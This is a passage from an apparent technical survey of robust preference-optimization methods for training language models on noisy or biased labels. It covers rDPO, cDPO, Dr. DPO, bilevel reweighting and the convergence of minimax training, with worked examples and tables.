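Biased preference labels can cause a similar problem. If many labellers favour padded answers, the policy comes to favour them too. The correct labels for short answers then have the highest losses, so trimming removes them.

A milder option is winsorizing, a statistical method that replaces values beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to DPO in *wDPO*, which *PORT* describes as reweighting whole sequences to limit the influence of outlier pairs. A revised version, *CompassDPO* (2026), focuses on safety training and uses the policy's own margins to control the effect of unreliable comparisons on each batch.

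The effect of a cap depends on whether it limits the loss or the pull. Capping the losses of the five pairs at 0.693 makes the fifth pair's loss constant near its current margin, so its gradient is zero, as if the pair had been deleted. Capping the pull at 0.5 instead leaves the fifth pair with 28% of the total pull.

### Correcting the loss at a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, a trainer can leave the weights equal and change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips at random with probability $\varepsilon$ below one half. Their method, rDPO, uses

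$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

A pair whose clean margin is $m$ contributes $\hat\ell(m)$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and $\hat\ell(-m)$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel in the expected contribution, leaving $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m)$. The corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals, in expectation, the DPO loss on clean labels.

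Since $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat\ell(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

rDPO adds the same constant, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to the pull of every pair. At a 20% flip rate, the constant is 1/3. This increases the pull of the fifth pair, which has the wrong label, but it increases the pull of the four correctly labeled pairs by a larger proportion, so the fifth pair's share of the total falls from 41% to 32%.

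Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, has the opposite sign. Its loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$, which penalizes large margins. On the 75/25 comparison with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, cDPO's best margin is 0.51, close to the margin that worst-case weights give at temperature 1.

For a comparison whose noisy labels favour one response with probability $q$, rDPO's best margin satisfies

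$$\sigma(u^*) = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

In the earlier example with a clean preference of 0.9 and 20% flips, $q$ is 0.74 and the formula returns 0.9. It returns 0.8 if the trainer assumes 10% flips, and 1.1 if the trainer assumes 30%. Because 1.1 isn't a probability, the margin then grows without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. A single rate also can't correct systematic bias. For the padded answer, $q$ is 0.365, and the formula stays below one half for every $\varepsilon$ below one half.

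The correction makes the loss noisier. For a pair with clean margin $m$, the corrected loss has variance $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,m^2/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. At margin 2, where the clean loss is 0.127, the standard deviation is 1.3 if 20% of labels are flipped and 4.9 if 40% are. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a log-linear policy with $d$ parameters, the reward lost to noise and limited data is of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ if the reference model's responses cover the features well. The factor $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}$ is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%.

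The correction helps less when a neural policy can fit each label separately. On a pair with only one label, the corrected loss has no lower bound. At a 20% flip rate, it keeps falling by about 1/3 for each additional unit of margin, whether the label is right or wrong.

| Method | Weights on pairs 1 to 5 | Fifth pair's share of pull |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 41% |
| Dr. DPO, temperature 2 | 0.26, 0.24, 0.22, 0.19, 0.09 | 23% |
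| Dr. DPO, temperature 1 | 0.31, 0.26, 0.22, 0.18, 0.04 | 12% |
| Dr. DPO, temperature 0.5 | 0.40, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13, 0.01 | 2% |
| Trimming 20% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0% |
| DORO, 20% trimmed, then worst half | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0% |
| rDPO, flip rate 20% | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 32% |

### Weights that lead

All these methods fix the weighting rule in advance. In the bilevel version, with the weights as leader and the policy as follower, a separate objective determines the weights.

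Qu and colleagues start from a comparison whose noisy labels favour $y_a$ with probability $q$. Labels for $y_a$ have weight $g^+$ and labels for $y_b$ have weight $g^-$, so the follower minimizes

$$-q\,g^+ \log\sigma(u) - (1-q)\,g^- \log\sigma(-u).$$

The derivative with respect to $u$ is $-q\,g^+(1-\sigma(u)) + (1-q)\,g^-\sigma(u)$. Setting it to zero and using $\sigma(u)/(1-\sigma(u)) = e^u$ gives the formula for the best margin used in earlier sections:

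$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

The leader measures this margin against clean labels, which favour $y_a$ with probability $\eta$. Its loss has a single minimum, at $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and it can reach any margin it likes by changing the ratio of the weights. It therefore chooses

$$\log\frac{g^+}{g^-} = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta} - \log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which cancels the noise exactly. With a clean preference of 0.9 and 20% random flips, labels for the better response need 3.2 times the weight of the others. With a clean preference of 0.99 and the same flips, they need 26 times the weight. So even when the flip rate is uniform, the right ratio depends on the clean preference, which is what training is meant to discover.

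This result requires unlimited data, a policy that can set each comparison's margin independently, and clean pairs whose selection doesn't depend on their labels. Qu and colleagues call it an idealized statement of what reweighting could recover, not a rule to apply directly.

In practice, Qu and colleagues train a small neural network to produce the weights. Its inputs are the pair's margin $m$ and the sum of the two implicit rewards ($\beta$ times each response's log-probability relative to the reference model). From these it computes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the weight is $\sigma(am+b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, this is Dr. DPO's weight at temperature 1, apart from scaling. They also test that fixed version, and on a summarization task its win rates are within one percentage point of Dr. DPO's.

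### The gradient through the policy's response

If the follower has reached a minimum $\theta^*$ of the weighted loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives there, the exact effect of changing one weight is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla F(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*),$$

where $F$ is the leader's objective. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. It may not even have an inverse, since a large network can often change in some directions without affecting the loss.

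Qu and colleagues look ahead by a single training step. From the current parameters $\theta$, they take a trial step on a batch of $N$ pairs with weights $v_i$ and step size $\alpha$:

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\, \nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial F(\hat\theta)}{\partial v_i} = -\frac{\alpha}{N}\,c_i, \qquad c_i = \nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top \nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

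If $c_i$ is positive, training on pair $i$ also lowers the leader's objective, so the pair's weight should rise.

Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ that measures how much it favours long answers. In training pair A the label favours the long answer, so the margin is $\theta$. In pair B the label favours the short answer, so the margin is $-\theta$. A trusted pair also favours the short answer. At $\theta = 0$, the gradients are −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and, with a very small trial step, 0.5 for the trusted pair. So $c_A$ is −0.25, $c_B$ is 0.25, and the leader shifts weight from A to B. Dr. DPO would give A and B equal weight because both margins are zero. The weighting network of Qu and colleagues can give them different weights only if their reward sums differ, because it receives no other information about them.

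Differentiating through the trial step directly would require keeping a record of second-order computations in memory. Qu and colleagues avoid this with a central difference. They move the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ along $d = \nabla F(\hat\theta)$, then the same distance the other way, and compare each pair's loss:

$$c_i \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon d) - \ell_i(\theta - \epsilon d)}{2\epsilon}.$$

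Evaluating the batch twice gives all $N$ coefficients without computing a separate gradient for each pair. The method also restricts training to LoRA parameters, small matrices added to a frozen model, so that $d$ has few enough entries to store. Each training step still needs gradients for the trial step, the leader's objective and the final update, whereas DPO needs one.

The one-step calculation takes less compute, but it changes the game somewhat because the leader anticipates only the policy's next step, not its best reply. A weight that helps immediately may not be best for the policy at the end of training. The convergence theory for bilevel methods, which a later section covers, has to account for this difference.

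### Replacing the clean validation set

The leader's objective normally requires clean preference pairs, which may be expensive or unavailable. Qu and colleagues replace them with a consistency test. They translate each prompt from English to Chinese and back, but leave both responses unchanged because rewriting a response could change which one is better. They use the policy's ranking under the original prompt as a provisional label if the policy prefers either response with probability at least 0.60, and discard less certain pairs. The leader then minimizes the DPO loss on the same responses with the back-translated prompt and that label.

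This objective rewards judgements that stay the same across both versions of the prompt, even if they are wrong. If every margin changed sign under both versions, the provisional labels would change too, and the objective would have the same value. A policy that always prefers the longer response also does well, since translating the prompt doesn't change the length of the responses. The policy therefore still depends on the noisy training labels to rank the responses correctly.

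In the experiments, the consistency test works about as well as a clean validation set, but all the injected errors are random flips. These don't teach the policy a consistent wrong rule, so they are the easiest errors for the test to detect. Even so, the learned weights don't always separate correct labels from flipped ones. On the summarization task with 20% flips, correct labels have a mean weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33, which cuts the flipped labels' share of the total weight from 20% to about 10%. On HH-RLHF with 40% flips, the means are 0.52 and 0.50, and the share falls only from 40% to 39%.

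### What the labels alone cannot settle

A dataset reveals at most $q$, which depends on both the clean preference rate and the error rates, so many combinations fit the same data. Each of these explanations of a 75/25 split fits it exactly:

| Explanation | Clean preference for the majority's response | Right margin |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees, and 25% of labels flip at random | 100% | No limit |
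| Most people agree, and 18.75% of labels flip at random | 90% | 2.20 |
| People disagree, and no label is wrong | 75% | 1.10 |
| The majority's response is padded, and 72% of those who should reject it choose it | 10% | −2.20 |

Dr. DPO at temperature 1 and rDPO with a flip rate of 25% both give the right margin in the first case, and DPO gives the right margin in the third. None of the three methods gets even the order right in the fourth.

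Methods that judge each pair separately face the same problem. *PLC-DPO* uses the policy's margin as evidence that a pair is clean, flipped or tied. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each pair a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of its label as $w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for that label. The policy trains on the pair as in DPO when $w = 1$ and with the label reversed when $w = 0$, and the pair has no effect when $w = 1/2$. A penalty keeps $w$ at 1 unless the policy contradicts the label strongly enough. The method also divides margins by a measure of their spread, because margins grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs.

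Reversing every label and replacing every $w$ with $1-w$ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood alone can't determine whether most labels are right or most are wrong. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, which leads it to treat most labels as right. Its theoretical guarantees require that first fit to point in roughly the right direction.

Even a perfect policy could not identify every flip. If the true margin of a comparison is $d$ and a flip has probability 1/2, the best possible test on a single label is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 12% at margin 2. A test can find all the flips among $n$ pairs if every true margin exceeds $\log n$ by a fixed proportion. For 60,000 pairs, $\log n$ is 11, and a margin of 11 means odds of about 60,000 to 1 on every comparison. If a fixed share of the comparisons have bounded margins, the chance of identifying every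 flip falls to zero as the dataset grows.

Other data can rule out some of the explanations. Suppose each labeller judges the 75/25 comparison twice. If everyone agrees and the errors are independent slips, a labeller's two answers match 62.5% of the time. If a quarter of labellers hold the minority view and nobody slips, the two answers always match. Repeated judgements can therefore separate random errors from disagreement, but they can't separate disagreement from a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer response. Detecting that bias takes outside evidence about which response is better, such as a checked calculation.

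## What it means for such training to converge

The weights change along with the policy, whether they come from an adversary or from a rule that discounts wrong labels. A claim that this process converges can refer to the final state of the run or an average over it, to a global or a local solution, and to any of several kinds of solution. Some of these claims give little information about the model that users end up with.

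### The last iterate and the average

Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ be the policy's parameters after each step. Last-iterate convergence means that $\theta_T$ approaches a solution as $T$ grows. Average-iterate convergence means only that the average of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ does. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines both for a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred response. Under mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the exponentiated gradient step, the average policy approaches the equilibrium while the policies themselves keep circling it.

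The deployed model is normally the last iterate. To deploy the average, a developer would have to store many past policies and draw on them for each reply, which Wang and colleagues consider too resource-intensive. Averaging the parameters gives a single model, but this is safe only for a log-linear policy. The worst-case loss is then convex, so the averaged parameters do at least as well as the iterates do on average. In the earlier toy network, averaging two parameter settings that each had a margin of 4 gave a margin of 0.

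Some guarantees apply to a randomly chosen iterate. Jin and colleagues analyse a procedure that returns one of its iterates uniformly at random, and they bound how far, in expectation, that iterate is from a solution. At least one iterate must then meet the bound, but the last one may not.

It matters less whether the data weights converge, because nobody deploys them.

### Three kinds of solution

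"Local" can describe either a solution or convergence. A local solution beats only the alternatives close to it, while a global one beats all of them. Local convergence means that training reaches a solution if it starts close enough.

A saddle point is another name for a Nash equilibrium. At a local saddle point, neither player gains by making a small move alone. Even local saddle points may not exist, as with $f(x,y) = \sin(x+y)$. Its second derivatives in $x$ and $y$ are always equal, so wherever both gradients are zero, $f$ is at a maximum in both variables or a minimum in both, while a saddle point requires one of each.

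Jin and colleagues therefore propose the local minimax point, which keeps the order of play. A point $(\theta^*, w^*)$ qualifies if there are a $\delta_0 > 0$ and a function $h$, with $h(\delta) \to 0$ as $\delta \to 0$, such that for every $\delta \le \delta_0$ and all $\theta$ and $w$ within $\delta$ of $\theta^*$ and $w^*$,

$$f(\theta^*, w) \le f(\theta^*, w^*) \le \max_{\|w' - w^*\| \le h(\delta)} f(\theta, w').$$

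This is the Stackelberg condition with both players restricted to small moves. The follower still responds after the leader moves, and $h$ allows the follower's moves to be larger or smaller than the leader's.

In the game $f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, for example, the point $(0,0)$ is a local minimax point but not a saddle point. If $y$ stays at 0, the minimizer can lower the loss by moving $x$ in either direction. But the maximizer responds with $y = 5x/2$, which raises the loss to $5.25x^2$, so the minimizer does best to stay at $x = 0$.

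A third target is a stationary point of the worst-case loss $\Phi(\theta) = \max_w f(\theta, w)$, a point where no small change in the policy lowers $\Phi$ to first order. Because $\Phi$ can have kinks, its slope may stay large right up to the minimum. Jin and colleagues measure progress with a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

$$\Phi_\lambda(\theta) = \min_{\theta'} \Big\{ \Phi(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\theta - \theta'\|^2 \Big\}.$$

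If its gradient has length $\epsilon$, there is a point at distance $\lambda\epsilon$ where $\Phi$ has a slope of at most $\epsilon$.

For a deployed model, the most important guarantee would be that the last iterate has nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss. Convergence to a stationary point or a local minimax point doesn't guarantee this, because a solution elsewhere may be much better. Even the full guarantee is useful only if the game's solution is a good model. For example, when labels are 75% correct and the adversary has a KL radius of 0.288, successful training ends at a margin of zero.

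### Two labels on one comparison

Suppose that a dataset contains the same comparison twice, with opposite labels. The policy's only parameter is its margin $\theta$ on the first label. The adversary gives weight $w$ to the first label and $1-w$ to the second. Since $\ell(-\theta) = \ell(\theta) + \theta$, the loss is

$$f(\theta, w) = w\,\ell(\theta) + (1-w)\,\ell(-\theta) = \ell(\theta) + (1-w)\,\theta,$$

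and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} = \sigma(\theta) - w, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} = -\theta.$$

Both are zero only at $\theta = 0$ and $w = 1/2$. The loss is convex in $\theta$ and linear in $w$, so this is the game's only saddle point.

By contrast, every point with $\theta = 0$ is a global Stackelberg equilibrium, because the two labels then have the same loss and any weight is a best reply. But at $w = 0.7$ the policy's gradient is −0.2, so training would not stay there. Nor is this point a local minimax point, because if the policy raises $\theta$ slightly, the adversary can push the loss above its original value only by moving $w$ below 1/2, which is not a small change. A global Stackelberg equilibrium therefore need not be a local minimax point, as Jin and colleagues prove with a different example.

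Now let both players take gradient steps at the same time, of size $a$ for the policy and $b$ for the adversary. Near the equilibrium, $\sigma(\theta) \approx 1/2 + \theta/4$. With $v = w - 1/2$, one step is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} \theta \\ v \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 - a/4 & a \\ -b & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta \\ v \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $b > a/64$, the eigenvalues of this matrix are complex and the players circle the equilibrium. The size of each eigenvalue is the square root of the determinant,

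$$\sqrt{1 - a\left(\tfrac{1}{4} - b\right)},$$

which is the average factor by which the distance changes per step. It is below 1 only if $b < 0.25$. (For smaller $b$, the players approach without circling, as long as $a$ is below 8.) The curvature of the DPO loss pulls the policy inward, and this contributes $-a/4$ to the determinant. Each player also responds to where the other was before the step, not where it is now, which adds $ab$ and pushes them outward. Both terms are proportional to $a$, so a smaller policy step slows the spiral but does not reverse it.

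An adversary with a step of 0.5 therefore drives the players away from the equilibrium until the limits on $w$ stop them. With $a = 1$, they end up in a cycle of about ten steps, with the weight moving between 0 and 1 and the margin between about −0.9 and 0.9. The final policy's preference probability for the first label's winner can be anywhere from 29% to 71%, depending on when the run stops.

This limit on the adversary disappears if the players take turns, with the adversary responding to the policy's new margin. The determinant is then $1 - a/4$ for every $b$, and the players converge to the equilibrium from nearby starting points whenever $ab < 4 - a/2$.

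### Exact replies and the KL penalty

An adversary that always plays its exact best reply puts all its weight on the label with the higher loss, so $w = 0$ when $\theta$ is positive and $w = 1$ when $\theta$ is negative. The policy's gradient then has magnitude at least 1/2, however close the margin is to zero. With a step size of 0.1, the policy eventually jumps back and forth across zero by about 0.05 at a time, and the weights flip between 0 and 1. Smaller policy steps make the jumps smaller, but the weights keep flipping.

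So the policy has nearly converged, although the weights have not. The gradient doesn't show that the policy is close, because the worst-case loss, $\log(1 + e^{|\theta|})$, has a kink at zero. At a margin of 0.05, the slope of the loss is still 0.51, while the slope of its Moreau envelope with $\lambda = 1$ is only 0.05.

The instability gets worse if the policy also plays its exact best reply. When all the weight is on one label, the policy's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the policy swings from one extreme to the other when the weight switches labels. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that alternating best replies may fail to converge even for a linear classifier in a game with a unique equilibrium. The adversary in their game alters inputs instead of weights.

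A KL penalty makes the adversary's reply smooth. With penalty coefficient $\tau$, the adversary maximizes

$$f(\theta, w) - \tau\big[w \log 2w + (1-w)\log 2(1-w)\big].$$

The second derivative of the adversary's payoff with respect to $w$ is now $-\tau\left(\frac{1}{w} + \frac{1}{1-w}\right)$, which is $-4\tau$ at $w = 1/2$. The payoff had no curvature before, and the new curvature pulls $w$ back toward $1/2$. The adversary's best reply becomes $w = \sigma(-\theta/\tau)$, which changes gradually as $\theta$ crosses zero.

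This permits a fast adversary. At $\tau = 0.1$, a step of $b = 1/(4\tau) = 2.5$, ten times the earlier limit, takes the adversary to its best reply in a single move near the equilibrium. With a policy step of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium then roughly halves at each step, whereas without the penalty it would grow by 11%. The adversary can also play its exact best reply, as KLDPO does within each batch, if the policy's step is below $8\tau/(1+\tau)$. This limit is 4 at $\tau = 1$ but only 0.08 at $\tau = 0.01$, so a low temperature requires small policy steps.

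The penalty also lets us apply a general result from Jin and colleagues, who study simultaneous training with very small steps as the follower becomes much faster than the leader. In the limit, the points where training can settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from possible exceptions where the follower's payoff has no curvature in some direction. Without the penalty, an adversary that only sets weights falls under these exceptions.

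However, a penalty can move the equilibrium. The equilibrium margin stays at zero when the two labels are equally common, but with 75/25 labels a temperature of 1 gives a margin of 0.55, whereas an adversary free to choose any weights would force it to zero. Wang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their game between policies. A stronger penalty makes the last iterate converge faster, but to a point further from the original equilibrium. They repeatedly replace the reference policy with the latest solution, and prove that this leads back to the original equilibrium. That remedy is of little use in data weighting, where the original equilibrium is a policy that has learned nothing from the comparison.

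*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) also obtains last-iterate convergence by penalizing both players, in a leader–follower game between two policies. The proof covers the tabular setting, where a policy stores a separate probability for every response, but not neural networks.

### The game without curvature

In the game $f(x,y) = xy$, neither player's loss has any curvature. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use it to explain oscillation when one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With step size $\eta$, simultaneous updates are

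$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

If you square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The players spiral outward however small the step. At $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium grows by 64% in 100 steps. The two-label game differs only in the policy's curvature, as the following factors show for simultaneous updates near the equilibrium with a policy step of 1.

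| Adversary's step | Two-label game, change in distance per step | Game $xy$, change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −11% | +2% |
| 0.10 | −8% | +5% |
| 0.25 | 0% | +12% |
| 0.50 | +12% | +22% |
| 1.00 | +32% | +41% |

The curvature of the DPO loss at margin $\theta$ is $\sigma(\theta)\,\sigma(-\theta)$, which is greatest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. A policy with large margins therefore behaves more like a player in the game $xy$, where the payoff has no curvature in either player's variable.

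When the players of $xy$ take turns updating, they stay at a bounded distance from the equilibrium but never reach it. The average of their positions converges, whereas under simultaneous updates it diverges. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a convergence rate for alternating updates in a wider class of such games. To make the last iterate converge, Gidel and colleagues recommend extrapolation, in which each player takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to update from the original position. In $xy$, this multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ at each step, so at $\eta = 0.1$ the distance falls by 39% in 100 steps.

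### Danskin's theorem

By Danskin's theorem, the policy's gradient step can treat the weights as fixed if the adversary's best reply is unique. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives a more general statement that also covers ties. It applies to any compact set $W$ of replies and any loss that is differentiable in $\theta$, with a gradient that is continuous in $\theta$ and $w$ together. The worst-case loss $\Phi$ then has a slope in every direction $d$, given by

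$$\Phi'(\theta; d) = \max_{w \in W^*(\theta)} d^\top \nabla_\theta f(\theta, w),$$

where $W^*(\theta)$ is the set of best replies. With a single best reply, this reduces to the gradient formula given earlier.

In the two-label game with $\tau = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, the best reply is $w = 0.269$ and the gradient is $0.731 - 0.269 = 0.462$. As a check, the penalized worst-case loss is $\log(1 + \cosh\theta)$, whose derivative at 1 is also 0.462.

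Here $f$ includes the adversary's penalty. If a trainer multiplies the losses by exponential weights and lets the software differentiate the result, the penalty is missing, so the part of the derivative that runs through the weights does not vanish. In the example, this method gives 0.659. The trainer must therefore treat the weights as constants when computing the gradient.

A tie between best replies causes a different problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* also claims that a small enough step against the gradient at any best reply lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes this with a counterexample. The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but where a tie puts a kink in that loss, it can rise in the opposite direction too.

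For example, suppose two preference pairs tie for the highest loss, with gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the adversary puts all its weight on the first. A small policy step of $-s(2,1)$ lowers the first loss by $5s$ but raises the second by $s$, so the worst-case loss rises. A step of $-s(0,1)$ lowers both by $s$. The policy would move in this direction if the adversary weighted the pairs 1/3 and 2/3, which is also a best reply because their losses are tied. With a KL penalty, the best reply is unique, so this problem does not arise.

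The theorem also assumes that the adversary's reply is the best one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a clearly suboptimal reply can make the policy's gradient misleading. This is a concern for TPO, which searches for bad prompt embeddings by gradient ascent. The best weights are easier to find, since a formula gives them once the losses are known. But KLDPO and the methods of Mandal and colleagues compute the weights within each batch, so they are not the best reply for the whole dataset.

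### What the final policy owes to the weights

Even if training converges, the weights may have had no influence on where it ends. They matter in the two-label game because the model can't fit both labels, but a model that can fit every label in its data may end at the same solution whatever the weights are.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the models classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those with equal weights. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.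 (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which probably raises it.) The weights still made little difference after they flipped 5% of the labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

The logistic loss helps explain this. For a pair with a large margin, the weighted loss is approximately

$$w_i\, e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log w_i)}.$$

A weight therefore acts like a fixed shift in the margin. Multiplying the weight by 256 shifts the margin by 5.5, which matters a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 1,000.

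Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, turn this into theorems that also cover weights that change during training, including those of robust optimization. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is training with equal weights.) In the simplest case, a linear model with squared loss, each gradient step is a linear combination of the training inputs whatever the weights, so the parameters can only move in the directions those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable setting of the parameters fits every target, and any weighting that drives the training error to zero must converge to it.

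With the logistic loss there is no such point, because the parameters grow without limit. Their direction, however, approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which maximizes the smallest margin for parameters of a given length and doesn't depend on the weights. A log-linear policy trained with DPO is a classifier of this kind, whose inputs are the differences between the two responses' features. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) also analyses the effect that Byrd and Lipton found, including cases where training optimizes the weights together with the model.

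The theorems of Zhai and colleagues rest on premises that preference learning may not meet:

- The inputs must be linearly independent. Two contradictory labels on the same comparison break this, because their feature differences are exact opposites.
- Each weight must approach a positive limit. Trimming and CVaR give some pairs no weight at all. The weights of KLDPO do meet the condition if the policy fits everything, since they become equal as all the losses approach zero.
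- The model must be linear or an extremely wide network that behaves almost like a linear model during training. For such networks with the logistic loss, which DPO uses, the result also needs a penalty on distance from the starting point, because without one the parameters grow until the linear approximation fails.
- Training must continue long enough to approach the limit.

The last premise is the most doubtful for language models, because DPO runs usually make only a few passes over the data. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

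A small example shows how slowly the weights lose their influence. Pair 1 has a correct label and weight 0.9. Pair 2 has a wrong label, and some method has reduced its weight to 0.1. Each margin is a separate parameter that starts at zero. With small steps, the margin $m$ of a pair with weight $w$ satisfies $m + e^m = 1 + wt$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. A new comparison has margin $m_1 - 2m_2$, which should be positive. With equal weights, its sign is always wrong, because $m_1 = m_2$.

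| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | New comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 10$ | 2.07 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| $t = 1{,}000$ | 6.80 | 4.57 | −2.3 |
| $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 13.71 | 11.51 | −9.3 |
| Penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}(m_1^2 + m_2^2)$, $\mu = 0.1$, until convergence | 1.56 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| The same penalty, $\mu = 0.001$ | 5.16 | 3.36 | −1.6 |

The gap between the two margins settles at $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ while both keep growing. After a short run, the policy answers the new comparison correctly because the wrong label has a low weight, but after a long run it gives the same wrong answer as with equal weights. Even at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the first margin is 19% larger than the second, so no practical run would reach the limit.

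A penalty on distance from the reference model can preserve the effect of the weights, but only if it is strong enough to keep the policy from fitting the data closely. In the table, the loss on the wrong label is 0.51 with the stronger penalty and 0.03 with the weaker one. Zhai and colleagues prove a version of this for wide networks with squared loss. If the penalized training error still falls below $\epsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of unweighted training by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their example, a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, equal weights, fixed unequal weights and Group DRO all ended at the same parameters with $\mu = 0.1$ but not with $\mu = 10$.

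Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large parameters also restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They object that the weights' effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, which makes it hard to choose sensible values for either the weights or the penalty strength.

DPO's $\beta$ scales the margin but is not a penalty of this kind. The loss on a pair with a single label still falls as the margin grows, so only stopping training keeps the policy near the reference model. The RLHF objective does have an explicit penalty.

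Changing the loss can also give the weights a lasting effect. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that fall like a power of the margin, $m^{-\alpha}$, instead of exponentially. Since $w\,m^{-\alpha} = (w^{-1/\alpha} m)^{-\alpha}$, a weight then rescales the margin instead of shifting it, so its effect grows with the margin.

The problem does not arise for pairs whose weights fall to zero, because the policy does not have to fit them. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) show that this can happen in bilevel training, where a small set of trusted examples guides the weights. They analyse very wide networks with squared loss and assume that the network represents examples of the same class as similar and examples of different classes as opposed. Under these conditions, the weights of all wrongly labelled examples soon fall to zero and the weights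 of correctly labelled examples rise to one. They stay there until the model fits the trusted examples closely.

Once the loss on the trusted data levels off, nothing guarantees that the weights of wrong labels stay near zero. The method adjusts the weights using the gradient of that loss, and as the gradient approaches zero, approximation errors start to move the weights. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues saw the weights of wrong labels rise slowly from zero. Earlier proofs that such methods reach a stationary point don't rule this out, because the model may have fitted the wrong labels at that point. Stopping when the loss on the trusted data levels off may therefore produce a better policy than training to convergence.

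## Convergence theorems and whether their assumptions hold

The weighted loss is linear in the weights for any policy, so data weighting is a nonconvex–concave game, in which the loss can be nonconvex only in the policy's parameters. Convergence guarantees for these games cover neural policies, but only guarantee reaching a stationary point of the worst-case loss. Stronger theorems assume a log-linear policy, or one that stores a separate probability for every response.

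### Worst-case weights with a neural policy

With a KL penalty, the adversary's exact best reply turns the worst-case loss into

$$\Phi_\tau(\theta) = \tau \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \exp(\ell_i(\theta)/\tau).$$

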